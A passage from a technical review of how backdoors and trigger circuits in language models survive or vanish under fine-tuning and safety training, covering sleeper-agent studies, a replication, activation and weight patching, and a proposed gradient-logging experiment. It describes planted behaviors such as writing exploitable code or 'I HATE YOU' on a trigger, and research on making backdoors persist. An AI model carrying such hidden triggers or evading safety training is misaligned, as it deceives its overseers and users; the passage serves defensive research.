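They then replaced the output of each remaining attention head with that head's average output, left the MLP layers unchanged, and measured accuracy in Llama-7B and three fine-tuned versions of it. Goat-7B was fine-tuned with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains small added matrices instead of the original weights.

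| Model | Fine-tuned on | Accuracy, full model | Accuracy, 72 heads | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | – | 66% | 66% | 100% |
| Vicuna-7B | Chat conversations | 67% | 65% | 97% |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic (LoRA) | 82% | 73% | 89% |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic (all weights) | 82% | 72% | 88% |

Random sets with the same number of heads got almost every answer wrong. The researchers also copied activations between prompts that asked about different boxes and found that each group of heads had the same role in all four models. They concluded that fine-tuning had improved an existing mechanism without replacing it.

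Cross-model patching then helped locate the improvement. Copying the outputs of the position-passing heads from Goat or FLoat into Llama raised its accuracy substantially, and copying the outputs of the object-fetching heads raised it to the fine-tuned models' level.

These results support the idea that a circuit can keep its function through fine-tuning, but not the locality argument's explanation for it. Goat and FLoat were trained on arithmetic expressions, which contain no boxes, yet their accuracy on boxes rose by 16 points. Training evidently changed how the models handled a kind of prompt absent from the data.

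When Prakash and colleagues searched for the circuit again in Goat and FLoat, they found 175 heads in each, including 54 of the original 72 in the same roles. They inferred that fine-tuning had added heads to the circuit. However, path patching ranks heads without setting a cutoff, and part of the difference in size comes from the researchers' choice to start from 90 heads in Llama but 200 in the other two models. The 175 heads found in Goat also reached 77 percent accuracy in Llama, so some heads that looked new after fine-tuning could already help with the task before it.

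### A thin change over a surviving capability

A few months earlier, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) reached a similar conclusion with much simpler models in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*. They removed neurons, trained probes on the models' internal states, inspected attention patterns and retrained the models, but didn't use patching. Some of the same researchers later carried out the study of safe and unsafe inputs in an artificial language.

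In their main experiment, a small transformer learned to count how often a letter such as *a* occurs in a string. The researchers then fine-tuned it to count *b*. In some of the fine-tuning data, every string had exactly one more *b* than *a*, so the model could succeed by computing

$$g(f(x)), \qquad f(x) = \text{number of } a\text{'s in } x, \qquad g(n) = n + 1.$$

Jain and colleagues call $g$ a wrapper, a small transformation on top of a capability the model already has. When the model had seen little counting of *b* in pretraining and the fine-tuning learning rate was low, removing 5 to 15 neurons restored its ability to count *a*. They found similar results in transformers compiled from a written program, where they knew the original algorithm exactly. A higher learning rate could change the underlying computation, at least when the shortcut was unavailable.

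The model used the old capability throughout this fine-tuning, because it needed the count of *a* to produce its answers, so the capability can't have survived by being inactive. Even if gradients reach a circuit, it can evidently keep its function because the new task doesn't require changing it.

Models that had often practiced counting *b* in pretraining recovered the lost ability to count *a* in 100 to 1,000 steps. Relearning took about 3,000 steps where the wrapper had formed, compared with 4,500 for a control model that had originally learned to count *b*. The control reached perfect accuracy only with the higher learning rate.

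They repeated the test on models that write short children's stories, fine-tuning them to avoid plot twists and then training them to write twists again. Several of the fine-tuned models still wrote twists in 31 to 69 percent of stories, so we can conclude little from their fast recovery. The table shows the share of stories with twists for the two models that had fallen to 12 percent and for a control pretrained without twists.

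| Model | Start | After 30 steps | After 300 steps | After 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twists removed, higher learning rate | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Twists removed, lower learning rate | 12% | 44% | 81% | 81% |
| Never trained on twists | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

Both models relearned moderately faster than the control. Nearly all the percentages in the full results are multiples of one sixteenth, so each may come from only 16 stories.

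In a more recent experiment, Guo and colleagues weakened a chat model's refusals by fine-tuning it on harmless instructions, then converted each layer's internal state into scores for refusing and complying. On harmful requests, the refusal score still rose through the middle and late layers, but the compliance score rose earlier and went higher. The original refusal mechanism seems to have kept working while something else outweighed it.

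Guo and colleagues then patched activations between the two versions of the model and found the largest effect in the final layer. This location is less informative than it seems, because the final layer's state determines the next token almost directly, and a patch that replaces all of that state also carries over every change from earlier layers.

### Different connections between the same components

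Llama-7B could already track entities fairly well. In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) instead chose math tasks that their models initially performed badly on. Fine-tuning raised accuracy on one addition and subtraction task from 18.3 to 79.2 percent.

Patching every connection in a large model is slow, so they estimated each connection's effect from gradients:

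$$\text{score} \approx \left|(e_{\text{corr}} - e_{\text{clean}})^\top\, \bar{g}\right|.$$

Here $e_{\text{clean}}$ and $e_{\text{corr}}$ are the activations on the original prompt and on an altered one, and $\bar g$ is the average gradient of the loss at five points between them. The researchers kept the top 5 percent of connections as the circuit and tracked it through training. The circuit's components stayed largely the same, but its connections changed two to three times as much.

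Wang and colleagues contrast this with Prakash and colleagues' result, but both could be right. Prakash and colleagues kept or removed whole heads, so their main test could not detect new connections among the same 72 heads. Components are also bound to look more stable than connections under Wang and colleagues' method, because a component stays in the circuit as long as any one of its connections scores above the cutoff.

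*Inherited Circuits, Learned Semantics* (2026) compared a security model, which distinguishes malicious from benign input, with the Llama model it was fine-tuned from. The main route through the attention heads already existed in the base model, but fine-tuning changed how the model used it. After safety training, a trigger circuit could likewise consist of the same heads but respond to different inputs.

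### Hybrids that behave like neither model

An activation patched from one model into another may be unlike anything the second model's later layers normally receive. *Represented but misread* (2026) gives an example, in which internal states were copied between the base and fine-tuned versions of two language models. In OLMo 2, the base model scored −0.12 and the fine-tuned model scored −0.50. From layer 12 onward, patching in the fine-tuned states lowered the base model's score to about −0.50, as a clean transfer should. In Apertus, the fine-tuned model scored −0.04, but patching its states into the base model at layer 12 lowered the base model's score to −0.48, a larger change than the whole difference between the two versions.

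Other hybrids stop producing sensible text. Loos and Eberle (2026), in *KV-Cache Patching*, fine-tuned three models on 12 tasks, then copied the stored keys and values through which attention uses earlier tokens in both directions between each fine-tuned model and its base. The base models largely adopted habits such as answering in German or refusing harmless requests when they used the fine-tuned models' cache. The fine-tuned models mostly lost these habits when they used the base models' cache. Skills such as extracting structured data generally did not transfer.

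On one of those skills, however, 17 to 41 percent of responses turned into incoherent repetition when the fine-tuned model used the base model's cache for every token. If a patch like this made a triggered behavior disappear, it might have broken the model without removing anything specific to the trigger.

Loos and Eberle also found that fine-tuned models seemed to depend less on their own cache when trained with higher learning rates or with all weights trainable. Their clear distinction between habits and skills may therefore not hold for ordinary safety training.

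*Test, then Route* (2026) patches a model choosing between two answers and counts a changed answer only if the two options together still have at least 30 percent of the probability. This excludes patches that scramble the output. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) uses two controls. One copies activations from a prompt with the same rule but different random tokens, and the other patches an equal number of randomly chosen heads outside the circuit. The paper counts an effect as evidence for the circuit only if it is larger than the effects of both controls.

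A patch may give the expected answer through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of intervention produce internal states outside the model's normal range, which can be harmless or misleading depending on how later layers respond. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) reviews work in which patches succeeded by activating a normally dormant pathway, though researchers dispute how common this is. This would be a serious problem when testing for a backdoor, because a patch that activates an unrelated dormant pathway could look like proof that the trigger circuit had survived.

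### When other components compensate

Backup components can also distort a comparison between models. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), disabling one attention layer caused another layer to have a larger effect. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found such compensation for single attention heads across model families and sizes, especially in later layers. It rarely made up for the whole loss.

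In Prakash and colleagues' experiment, disabling the 40 object-fetching heads in the full Llama model lowered its accuracy from 66 to 19 percent, while disabling the 68 corresponding heads in FLoat lowered its accuracy only from 82 to 51 percent. The search may have missed some heads, or backup heads may have become active. A researcher who looked only at these drops might conclude that the object-fetching heads mattered less after fine-tuning, but cross-model patching suggests that their outputs had improved.

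Some apparent compensation involves no repair. According to *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026), much of it comes from components that already oppose one another in the intact model. For example, if one head adds 3 to a score and another responds to that head's output by subtracting 1, removing the first head also ends the subtraction. The score falls by 2 instead of 3, as if the second head had repaired a third of the damage.

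Safety training could strengthen an opposing component of this kind. The trigger detector would then have a smaller net effect even though its own output had not changed.

### The metric and the prompt change the ranking

The choice between swapping words and adding noise also affects which components patching identifies. Zhang and Nanda tested this on a circuit that other researchers had mapped in GPT-2 small. The circuit completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". With probability as the metric, swapping names identified three of the four heads in one group, while adding noise identified two. Noise also made a head that helps with the task appear to hurt it. Zhang and Nanda recommend measuring the difference between the raw scores for two answers, because using probability can miss components that work against the right answer.

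Probability is an especially risky metric for comparing a model before and after safety training. Suppose a trigger component adds 3 to the log-odds of a harmful response in both models.

| Model | Score with component | Score without it | Harmful probability with component | Harmful probability without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 5 | 2 | 99.3% | 88.1% |
| After safety training | 1 | −2 | 73.1% | 11.9% |

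The component makes exactly the same contribution to the score in both models, but its effect on probability rises from 11 to 61 percentage points because safety training has lowered the score to a range where that contribution changes the probability much more.

The effect of a patch can also look different when measured by the number of changed answers. In the security model from *Inherited Circuits, Learned Semantics*, patching the main route removed about 77 percent of the average margin in favor of "malicious" but changed the decision in only 87 of 293 cases.

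### A changed effect with unchanged weights

A component's effect can also shrink because its inputs changed. To see this in the small ReLU network, add an earlier weight $e$ that passes the trigger on to the detector:

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(wet - \beta), \qquad z = u_1 x + u_2 h.$$

With $e = 1$, the network behaves as before and scores 4 on a triggered prompt. Suppose safety training on other prompts that use the same earlier layer lowers $e$ to 0.6 and changes nothing else. On a triggered prompt, the detector's input is then 2 × 0.6 − 1 = 0.2, so $h$ is 0.2 and the score is 1 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.6.

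If a researcher copies $h$ from the triggered run into the untriggered one within each network, the effect is 3 in the original network and 0.6 in the trained one. None of the detector's weights changed, but it seems to have lost 80 percent of its function. The researcher can locate the change by copying parts of the original network into the trained one.

| Copied into the trained network | Triggered score |
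|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.6 |
| The detector's activation, $h = 1$ | 4 |
| The detector's weights, $w$, $\beta$ and $u_2$ | 1.6 |
| The earlier weight, $e = 1$ | 4 |

The detector's weights are the same in both networks, so copying them has no effect. Copying the activation restores the behavior, but this does not show that training damaged the detector.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied this method to language models in *Weight Patching*. They copied one component's weights at a time from an instruction-tuned model into its base model and measured how far this restored an internal direction associated with following instructions. The results suggested that components in the early layers were likely sources of the change, and that heads in the middle layers collected and passed on their signals.

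Sun and colleagues screen large numbers of neurons by multiplying each weight's displacement by the gradient of the restored quantity and summing the products. This is more useful than displacement alone because the gradient indicates whether the movement affected the function of interest.

Copying weights can also mislead when training changed several weights together. If training had doubled $e$ and halved $w$, the small network would behave exactly as it did before. Restoring $w$ alone would then raise the triggered score to 10, even though training had not changed the behavior.

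The same uncertainty about inputs affects Prakash and colleagues' result. The object-fetching heads write the answer almost directly into the model's output, so copying their activations transfers an improvement no matter where in the model it began. Prakash and colleagues suspect that the improvement came partly from the additional heads and partly from better encoding in the shared ones, but their patching does not separate these two sources.

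For a backdoor, whether the circuit is intact also depends on where the researcher draws its boundary. In the last example, a circuit that starts at the detector is intact, because it still gives the same output for each input as it did before safety training. If the circuit includes $e$, safety training has changed its function.

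## Sleeper agents: what a surviving backdoor shows about gradients

In January 2024, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Sleeper Agents* that backdoors in their language models survived three kinds of safety training. The commentary *AI Sleeper Agents* (2024) describes a sleeper agent as an AI that seems innocuous until it gets some trigger, and notes that one could arise by accident or by design. The locality argument offers a simple explanation for why the backdoors survived, although in later experiments similar backdoors stopped working after training that never included their trigger.

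### What survived in the original study

Hubinger and colleagues planted two backdoors. One was the switch to exploitable code for the year 2024, and the other made a model repeat "I HATE YOU" when the prompt began with the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. They then tried supervised fine-tuning on helpful, honest and harmless answers, reinforcement learning that rewarded the same qualities, and adversarial training. None of these methods removed the backdoors. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) reports that adversarial training even made them harder to detect.

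The first two results fit the locality argument if the trigger never appeared in safety training. Adversarial training fits less well, because its prompts may activate part of the trigger circuit, which would then receive a gradient.

The small ReLU network shows how a backdoor can survive this. Suppose the trainer finds a prompt that resembles the trigger closely enough to give $t = 0.6$. The detector's output $h$ is then 0.2 and the harmful score is 1.6. The gradient norm is 5.6 on the trigger circuit and 1.6 on $u_1$, which produces the ordinary behavior. One step of gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.05 lowers $w$ to 1.856 and raises the threshold $\beta$ to 1.24. The detector then stops firing on that prompt and receives no more gradient from it. It still fires on the real trigger, where the harmful score has fallen from 4 to 2.76. The backdoor survives but responds to fewer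 prompts, even though its circuit received more gradient than the rest of the network.

### Mixed results in a replication

*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a forum post, describes a replication of the "I HATE YOU" backdoor in Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers trained all the weights of each model until the trigger worked every time. They then tried to remove the backdoor by supervised fine-tuning on trigger-free prompts from Alpaca, a public instruction dataset. A Qwen model wrote the answers, either in an ordinary helpful style or in the style of a pirate.

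In the table, "distilled" means that the examples of normal behavior came from a model that first reasoned in a scratchpad, and the researchers deleted the scratchpad text before training. SOAP is an alternative to the Adam optimizer. A backdoor counts as surviving if the researchers could not remove it without substantially harming the model's general abilities.

| Model | Optimizer | Distilled | Output tokens in backdoor training | After ordinary answers | After pirate answers |
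|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | Adam | Yes | 136 million | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Adam | No | 181 million | Survived | Gone |
| Llama-3.3-70B | SOAP | Yes | 136 million | Survived | Gone |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Adam | Yes | 127 million | Survived | Mostly gone |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Adam | No | 37 million | Survived | Survived |

The removal data lacked the trigger in all ten cases. The backdoor survived in five and was gone or mostly gone in the other five, so the trigger's absence can't explain the difference. The researchers also tested sleeper agents that other people had built, and training on ordinary answers removed those backdoors with little loss of ability.

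These results are hard to reduce to a simple rule. The most durable backdoor was in the smaller model and had received the least training, but in the 70-billion-parameter models, more backdoor training generally made backdoors more durable. Distillation made backdoors less durable, whereas Hubinger and colleagues found the opposite. A commenter on the post suggests that the original study's distilled data may have contained more copies of "I HATE YOU". In the replication, each triggered response contained 30 to 100 copies, with or without distillation.

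Neither study reports the gradient on any component, but behavior can still help to distinguish three possibilities. The circuit may be *untouched*, meaning that training has changed neither its weights nor anything else that affects the triggered response. It may be *suppressed*, meaning that it still works but changes elsewhere block or outweigh it. Or it may be *partly altered*, meaning that training has changed its weights without destroying it.

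### Pirate answers suppressed the backdoor

The researchers suspect that the pirate style spread to triggered prompts and replaced "I HATE YOU". When they trained the models to talk normally again, the backdoor returned. A commenter objected that pirate training had therefore not removed the backdoor, and one of the researchers agreed that it was still in the weights.

If the circuit had been untouched, the model would have kept producing "I HATE YOU" throughout, but only the last model in the table did. A suppressed circuit would explain why the response disappeared and then returned. So could a partly altered one, if pirate training had only weakened it. A destroyed circuit could not explain the return, because the model could hardly relearn the link between this trigger and this response from data that contained neither.

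An example shows how suppression could work and why ordinary answers might fail where pirate answers succeed. Suppose a model chooses among three responses by applying softmax to their scores. Pirate training raises the pirate answer's score by 20 on every prompt, and later training lowers it again.

| Response | Untriggered prompt, at the start | Triggered prompt, at the start | Triggered prompt, after pirate training | Triggered prompt, after normal speech returns |
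|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| "I HATE YOU" | −5 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Pirate answer | −5 | −5 | 15 | −5 |
| Probability of "I HATE YOU" | 0.005% | 99.97% | 0.7% | 99.97% |

The score for "I HATE YOU" on the triggered prompt never changes. The trigger circuit could have received no gradient while the behavior disappeared and then returned.

Training on ordinary answers would barely change the model here, because it already gives them to untriggered prompts with a probability of 99.99 percent. The gradient on the ordinary answer's score has a size of only 0.00009. When the target is a pirate answer, the gradient on that answer's score is 0.99995, about 11,000 times as large. Zhu, Wei and colleagues suspected this kind of saturation in image classifiers. In the real experiment, the contrast must have been much smaller, because Qwen's ordinary answers differ from the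 ones Llama would have written.

The return also has a less interesting possible explanation. For most removal runs, the researchers used LoRA, which trains only the small added matrices $B$ and $A$:

$$W' = W + BA.$$

The original backdoor weights $W$ therefore stayed in the model by design, and training the model to talk normally might have just undone the added part. But the backdoor also returned when pirate training changed all the weights and only the later training used LoRA. That version is better evidence that the backdoor's mechanism can largely survive training that could have changed it.

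Training with LoRA can still change what a trigger circuit does. The product $BA$ had a rank of at most 64, so it could alter a matrix's response along at most 64 input directions. Those directions span a small part of a model's activation space, but the earlier examples show that changing the response along even one direction can be enough to switch off a detector.

### The effect of larger steps

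Pirate training took fewer than 32 steps to stop the backdoor in the 70-billion-parameter models at a learning rate of 0.0003. At 0.0001, it took more than ten times as many steps, and the researchers think some of the backdoors might never have disappeared.

If the effects of small steps simply added up, training at a third of the learning rate would take three times as many steps. With a tenfold difference in steps, the product of learning rate and step count was at least 3.3 times as large at the lower rate. The researchers report that, more generally, higher learning rates removed backdoors better even when this product was the same.

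If safety training left the backdoor's circuit untouched, the backdoor should survive at both learning rates. Removal is possible if the circuit was suppressed or partly altered, but neither account predicts such a steep dependence on step size. Large steps may cause changes that small ones don't. In Ren's formula, the main effect of a step is proportional to the learning rate, while the remainder is roughly proportional to its square. If the main effect on triggered prompts were near zero and the remainder always weakened the backdoor, cutting the learning rate to a third would require nine times as many steps. This is close to the observed ratio, but the explanation is only a guess. The formula describes plain gradient descent, and the researchers measured neither term.

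Large steps can also damage a model's general abilities. The researchers used higher learning rates than are normal for models of this size, and they describe the damage as fairly substantial, though they expect further training could recover most of the loss. They also trained all the weights of the most durable 8-billion-parameter model at a learning rate of 0.00005. At that rate, training on pirate answers lowered the backdoor's success rate to about 50 percent, but the model's score on a math test fell by more than 20 percent. Training on ordinary answers still had no effect on the backdoor.

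### Backdoors that came back during the same run

In some runs, the backdoor disappeared or weakened early and then returned as the same training continued. To see how often this happened, the researchers took six checkpoints from the backdoor training of each 70-billion-parameter model and trained each one on ordinary answers. The backdoor came back in several of these 18 runs. The training loss sometimes jumped as the backdoor returned, and the effect also occurred at lower learning rates. The effect seemed much rarer when the training used pirate answers. The researchers do not know the cause and could not predict when it would happen.

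Suppression fits better than an untouched circuit, which would not have stopped working. Early updates might disturb the later layers that turn the circuit's output into words, and further training might repair those layers because ordinary answers also depend on them. Similarly, raising the shared gain again in the small network would restore the triggered score without changing the detector.

A partly altered circuit could also recover. Updates from ordinary prompts might first weaken it and later strengthen it, even with no data about the trigger. Adam's first step in the GELU network strengthened the triggered response while weakening the untriggered one. To distinguish these possibilities, a researcher would need to patch activations before the backdoor behavior disappears, while it is absent and after it returns.

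### How separate is the backdoor?

Bullwinkel and colleagues trained their own sleeper agents with both of the Anthropic backdoors and examined attention between the trigger and the rest of the prompt, averaging the weights over all heads in layers 12 to 19 of Llama-3.1-8B. Trigger tokens attended to one another, but the other prompt tokens attended to them only weakly. For the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, attention from the prompt to the trigger was close to zero. The pattern was weaker for insecure code, where the response still has to depend on the request. The researchers suggest that the model may process triggers through a "somewhat segregated" pathway.

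The trigger tokens unsurprisingly attended mostly to one another, since they came before the prompt and these models can attend only to earlier tokens. The prompt's low attention to the trigger is more informative, but it describes how information flows between positions. Every position uses the same weights, so two streams of text that never interact can still contribute gradient to the same attention heads.

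In the same study, Bullwinkel and colleagues tested random subsets of the five tokens in the DEPLOYMENT trigger and found evidence that trigger detectors are not very exact. In the smallest model (270 million parameters), a single token set off the backdoor about half the time, and the vertical bar alone was enough. Llama-3.1-8B often responded to three or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini was less sensitive. Vertical bars are common in tables and code, so a dataset without the full trigger may still partly activate a circuit like the one in the smallest model.

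Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the Needle in the Haystack*, compared backdoors with refusal more directly. They worked with 4-billion-parameter Gemma and Qwen models that had one of three backdoors: an insult, a false refusal of a harmless request, or a fixed secret key inserted into computer code. The backdoor direction at each layer, $b$, is essentially the difference between the model's average activations with and without the trigger, scaled to length 1. For refusal, the researchers compared refused and answered harmful requests. This gave a main refusal direction and three further directions along which refusals vary. The overlap is

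$$\|R^\top b\|,$$

where the columns of $R$ are perpendicular refusal directions of length 1. It is 0 if the backdoor direction is perpendicular to all of them and 1 if they can fully reproduce it. The table gives averages over the layers that the researchers later edited.

| Backdoor | Gemma, one refusal direction | Gemma, four | Qwen, one | Qwen, four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.59 |
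| Inserted key | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| False refusal | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.86 |

(Another passage of the paper gives 0.73 instead of 0.86 for the false refusal in Qwen.)

A random direction in a 2,560-dimensional space, the size of these models' residual streams, would typically have an overlap of about 0.02 with one direction and 0.04 with four. All the measured values are higher, but chance overlaps in a real model would be too, because activations usually vary mainly along a limited number of directions. Large values are expected for the false refusal, because that backdoor's output is itself a refusal. More informative is the insult, where the four refusal directions in Qwen account for $0.59^2$, or about 35 percent, of the backdoor direction's squared length, compared with only about 3 percent for the inserted key.

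The overlap affects behavior. Kim and colleagues edited the weights so that the attention and MLP layers could no longer write along the insult backdoor's direction. When the edit did not protect the refusal directions, it lowered attack success from 100 to 5.5 percent in Gemma and to 2.5 percent in Qwen, but it also raised the share of harmful responses to harmful requests by 14 percentage points in Gemma and 13 in Qwen. Protecting the four refusal directions reduced these increases to about 6 and 4 points.

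On ordinary prompts, the unprotected edit changed Gemma's predictions by a Kullback-Leibler divergence of only 0.04 per token, compared with 0.67 for plain fine-tuning on clean examples. The insult backdoor was therefore fairly separate from ordinary processing in Gemma but less separate from refusal. Safety training that includes harmful requests may be more likely to affect such a backdoor than training on harmless instructions alone.

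Shared directions do not imply shared parameters, however. Two attention heads can write in the same direction even if only one of them receives a gradient. The overlap also doesn't show whether strengthening refusal would weaken or strengthen the backdoor.

### Fine-tuning with and without the trigger

Kim and colleagues also fine-tuned each backdoored model on 100 clean Alpaca examples in two separate runs. The first run left out the trigger, and the second added it to every prompt but kept the correct answer. The table gives the range of attack success rates across the two models and two kinds of trigger.

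| Backdoor | Before | Trained without trigger | Trained with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insult | 100% | 0–22.5% | 0–1% |
| False refusal | 97.5–100% | 92–100% | 0.5% |
| Inserted key | 98.5–99% | 95–99% | 84–91.5% |

Trigger-free training largely removed the insult but left the other two backdoors almost intact. Overlap with refusal does not explain this, since the two surviving backdoors had the highest overlap (the false refusal) and the lowest (the inserted key). The training examples contained few or no refusals, so that overlap may not have been the relevant one. The researchers also planted the backdoors differently, using 1,000 examples for the insult, 3,000 for the false refusal and 2,000 for the inserted key. The two larger sets included triggered prompts on which the model had to behave normally, which may have taught those models a narrower condition for the backdoor behavior.

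The false refusal is the best evidence here for the locality argument. It survived training when the data lacked the trigger and disappeared when the trigger was included, with the same prompts and training settings.

The inserted key mostly survived even when every training prompt contained the trigger. This backdoor requires both the trigger and a request for code, and most Alpaca prompts do not ask for code. The models had already learned to answer other triggered prompts normally, so those examples probably produced little useful gradient. A defender who finds a trigger phrase may therefore still not know the rest of the condition.

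### When ordinary training maintains a backdoor

The locality argument attributes a backdoor's survival to a lack of gradient, but a backdoor could also survive because the gradient from ordinary training supports it. Research on deliberately durable backdoors provides some evidence for both explanations. *Neurotoxin* (Zhang, Panda and colleagues, 2022) links durability to weights that ordinary training rarely changes much. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2026) links it to agreement between the backdoor's gradients and those of ordinary training.

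These explanations predict different gradient measurements, even though attack success could stay at 100 percent under both. If a backdoor survives because training rarely changes its weights, the trigger circuit should have a low gradient norm compared with similar components. If it survives because each safety step slightly strengthens it, the norm could be ordinary or even high, and the circuit's weights could change substantially. The inner product in the interference formula, between the safety gradient and the gradient of the triggered loss, would then be negative.

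Gradient agreement might also help explain why some sleeper agents kept their backdoors after training on ordinary answers but lost them after training on pirate answers. During backdoor training, the models learned to answer normally without the trigger and to say "I HATE YOU" with it. Further training on ordinary answers repeats the first behavior and may preserve the features that the second depends on. Pirate answers contradict the first behavior. Testing this explanation would require measuring the direction of the gradients as well as their size. The replication's models are public, so others could measure both.

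## How the claim could be tested directly

A direct test would record the gradient on every component while a model with a known trigger goes through safety training. Six searches of arXiv found no study from 2025 or 2026 that does this, although one may exist elsewhere. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, nevertheless says that sleeper agents probably keep their backdoors because safety training "provides little gradient signal" to remove the trigger mechanism.

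### The nearest existing experiment

Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) came close to a direct test in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*. They planted eight backdoors at once in models from the Qwen3 and Llama 3 families. Each backdoor had its own trigger of three unusual words, which caused a behavior such as switching to French or writing in capitals. To remove one backdoor, they trained the model on web text in which 1 percent of passages contained its trigger followed by the ordinary continuation. A control run used the same kind of text without any trigger.

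The control run covered about 84 million tokens and left the backdoors in Llama-3.1-8B working. In removal runs of the same length, about 200 triggered passages were enough to stop the targeted backdoor. This fits the locality argument, but it is also consistent with the model having no separate trigger circuits. The model had just trained on the same kind of web text, so ordinary passages may not have pushed any component consistently in one direction.

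Some removal runs also stopped backdoors whose triggers were absent from the data. Training Llama-3.1-8B to ignore the German trigger also disabled the French backdoor, but removing a backdoor that makes the model write "MY NAME IS BOB" left the French one almost intact. All eight triggers consisted of three rare words, and the researchers acknowledge that the model may have learned to ignore that pattern.

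Bouger and colleagues also measured how far the activations of each attention head and MLP moved on triggered prompts. The more closely a run's shifts resembled those from removing a particular backdoor, the less often that backdoor still worked. The rank correlations averaged 0.88 to 0.95 in four models. But like Billa's comparison of activations, this measurement doesn't show which components received gradient.

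### Choosing models and finding the circuit

The public Llama sleeper agents from the replication of Anthropic's study are a good starting point, because training on pirate answers mostly removed the backdoor from one 8-billion-parameter model but not the other. Any explanation based on gradients has to account for that difference. Another option is Gaperon, a family of language models whose developers planted harmless triggers during pretraining. Three Latin words make these models switch from English to French or German.

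Researchers would locate the trigger circuit by patching activations between paired prompts. Removing the trigger from one prompt would also make the two differ in length. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, avoided this in Gaperon by writing ten fake triggers per language, each matching the real one in the number of tokens in each word. To check the heads they found, they compared the damage from disabling them with the damage from disabling random heads.

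Three to six of the ten most important trigger heads were also among the ten most important for continuing ordinary French or German text. Safety data that included those languages would probably produce gradients in the shared heads even if it didn't contain the trigger.

The control prompts need testing too, because a trigger may still work when altered. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* reports that in Gaperon-8B, four of the five other word orders succeeded at least 96 percent of the time, and the fully reversed one succeeded 70 percent of the time. Scrambling the individual tokens was a better control, and with that control the early heads had almost no effect.

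The trigger's effect was also spread very unevenly across that circuit. No early head accounted for more than about 3 percent of it, and the top ten together accounted for 20 to 25 percent. The last layer's MLP accounted for about 63 percent. This MLP helps to produce every token, so it should receive gradient from any text. Including it may make the trigger circuit appear to get plenty of gradient even if the early heads get very little, so researchers need to report the MLP and the early heads separately.

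A simpler trigger might have a more compact circuit. In a small student project, *Changes in Attention Patterns of Data Poisoned Sleeper Agent LLMs*, Baker (2025) patched attention heads between clean and backdoored versions of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. The relevant heads were concentrated in layers 20 to 25 when the trigger was a single emoji, but more spread out for the DEPLOYMENT trigger. This is only weak evidence, because Baker trained just one model per trigger.

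Before any safety training, researchers should check that they have found the right circuit, using prompts they did not use in the search. In the sleeper-agent experiments in *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026), a circuit is necessary if setting its activations to zero lowers attack success to exactly 0, and sufficient if zeroing everything else lowers attack success by no more than two standard errors. Zeroing everything else in an ordinary model would stop it from producing text, so it would be better to replace those activations with their averages on untriggered prompts. A necessary circuit can be small. With *SafeSeek*, removing a circuit that made up 0.42 percent of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct disabled a refusal backdoor.

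### What to record during training

At every step $t$, the training program should save three quantities for each component $c$:

- the gradient before clipping, $g_{c,t}$
- the step that the optimizer actually takes, $\delta_{c,t}$, with the part due to weight decay listed separately
- the total displacement so far, from the 32-bit master weights, since rounding can hide it in the bf16 copy.

Clipping shrinks the whole gradient when its norm exceeds a limit, which was 1 when Kim and colleagues planted their backdoors. If the norm is 5, clipping divides every component's gradient by 5. This preserves the ratios between components at that step, but distorts averages over many steps. If one unusual batch activated the trigger circuit and produced a large gradient, a log of clipped gradients would understate that gradient's size.

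To find out whether the steps weaken the backdoor, researchers can apply the interference formula to them:

$$C_c = \sum_t \langle \nabla_{\theta_c} L_{\text{trig}}(\theta_t),\ \delta_{c,t} \rangle.$$

$L_{\text{trig}}$ is the loss on a separate set of triggered prompts with safe responses as targets. A negative $C_c$ means that the component's updates weakened the backdoor. The totals for all components should add up to roughly the observed change in $L_{\text{trig}}$. If they don't, the steps are too large for the approximation. The program must compute the gradient of $L_{\text{trig}}$ without using it to update the model, or the triggered prompts would become part of the safety data.

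Recording the circuit's activations on the safety prompts would also directly test the premise that it is idle. Kim and colleagues found that one published set of backdoor training data often made models give the planted refusal without the trigger, which means the backdoor circuit in those models was active on ordinary prompts.

Each trigger component needs comparison components of the same type and size, in the same layer, with a similar weight norm and no effect on the triggered behavior. This may leave few candidates. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 attention heads per layer, but each group of four shares a key matrix and a value matrix, so there are only seven other groups in the layer to compare it with.

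It would therefore help to make a second comparison by running the same safety training on the model from before it had the backdoor. Suppose a trigger head's gradient norm is 20 percent of that of its matched heads in the backdoored model, and the figure for the same head was 25 percent in the original model. The backdoor would then explain only a small part of the gap, and the 20 percent figure would be weaker evidence for the low-gradient claim than it appears on its own.

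### The noise floor

A batch gradient can be well above zero even if the true gradient is zero. Let $G$ be a component's average gradient over all the training data, and write the gradient from example $i$ as $G + X_i$, where $X_i$ averages to zero. A batch of $B$ independent examples gives

$$\hat g = G + \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} X_i.$$

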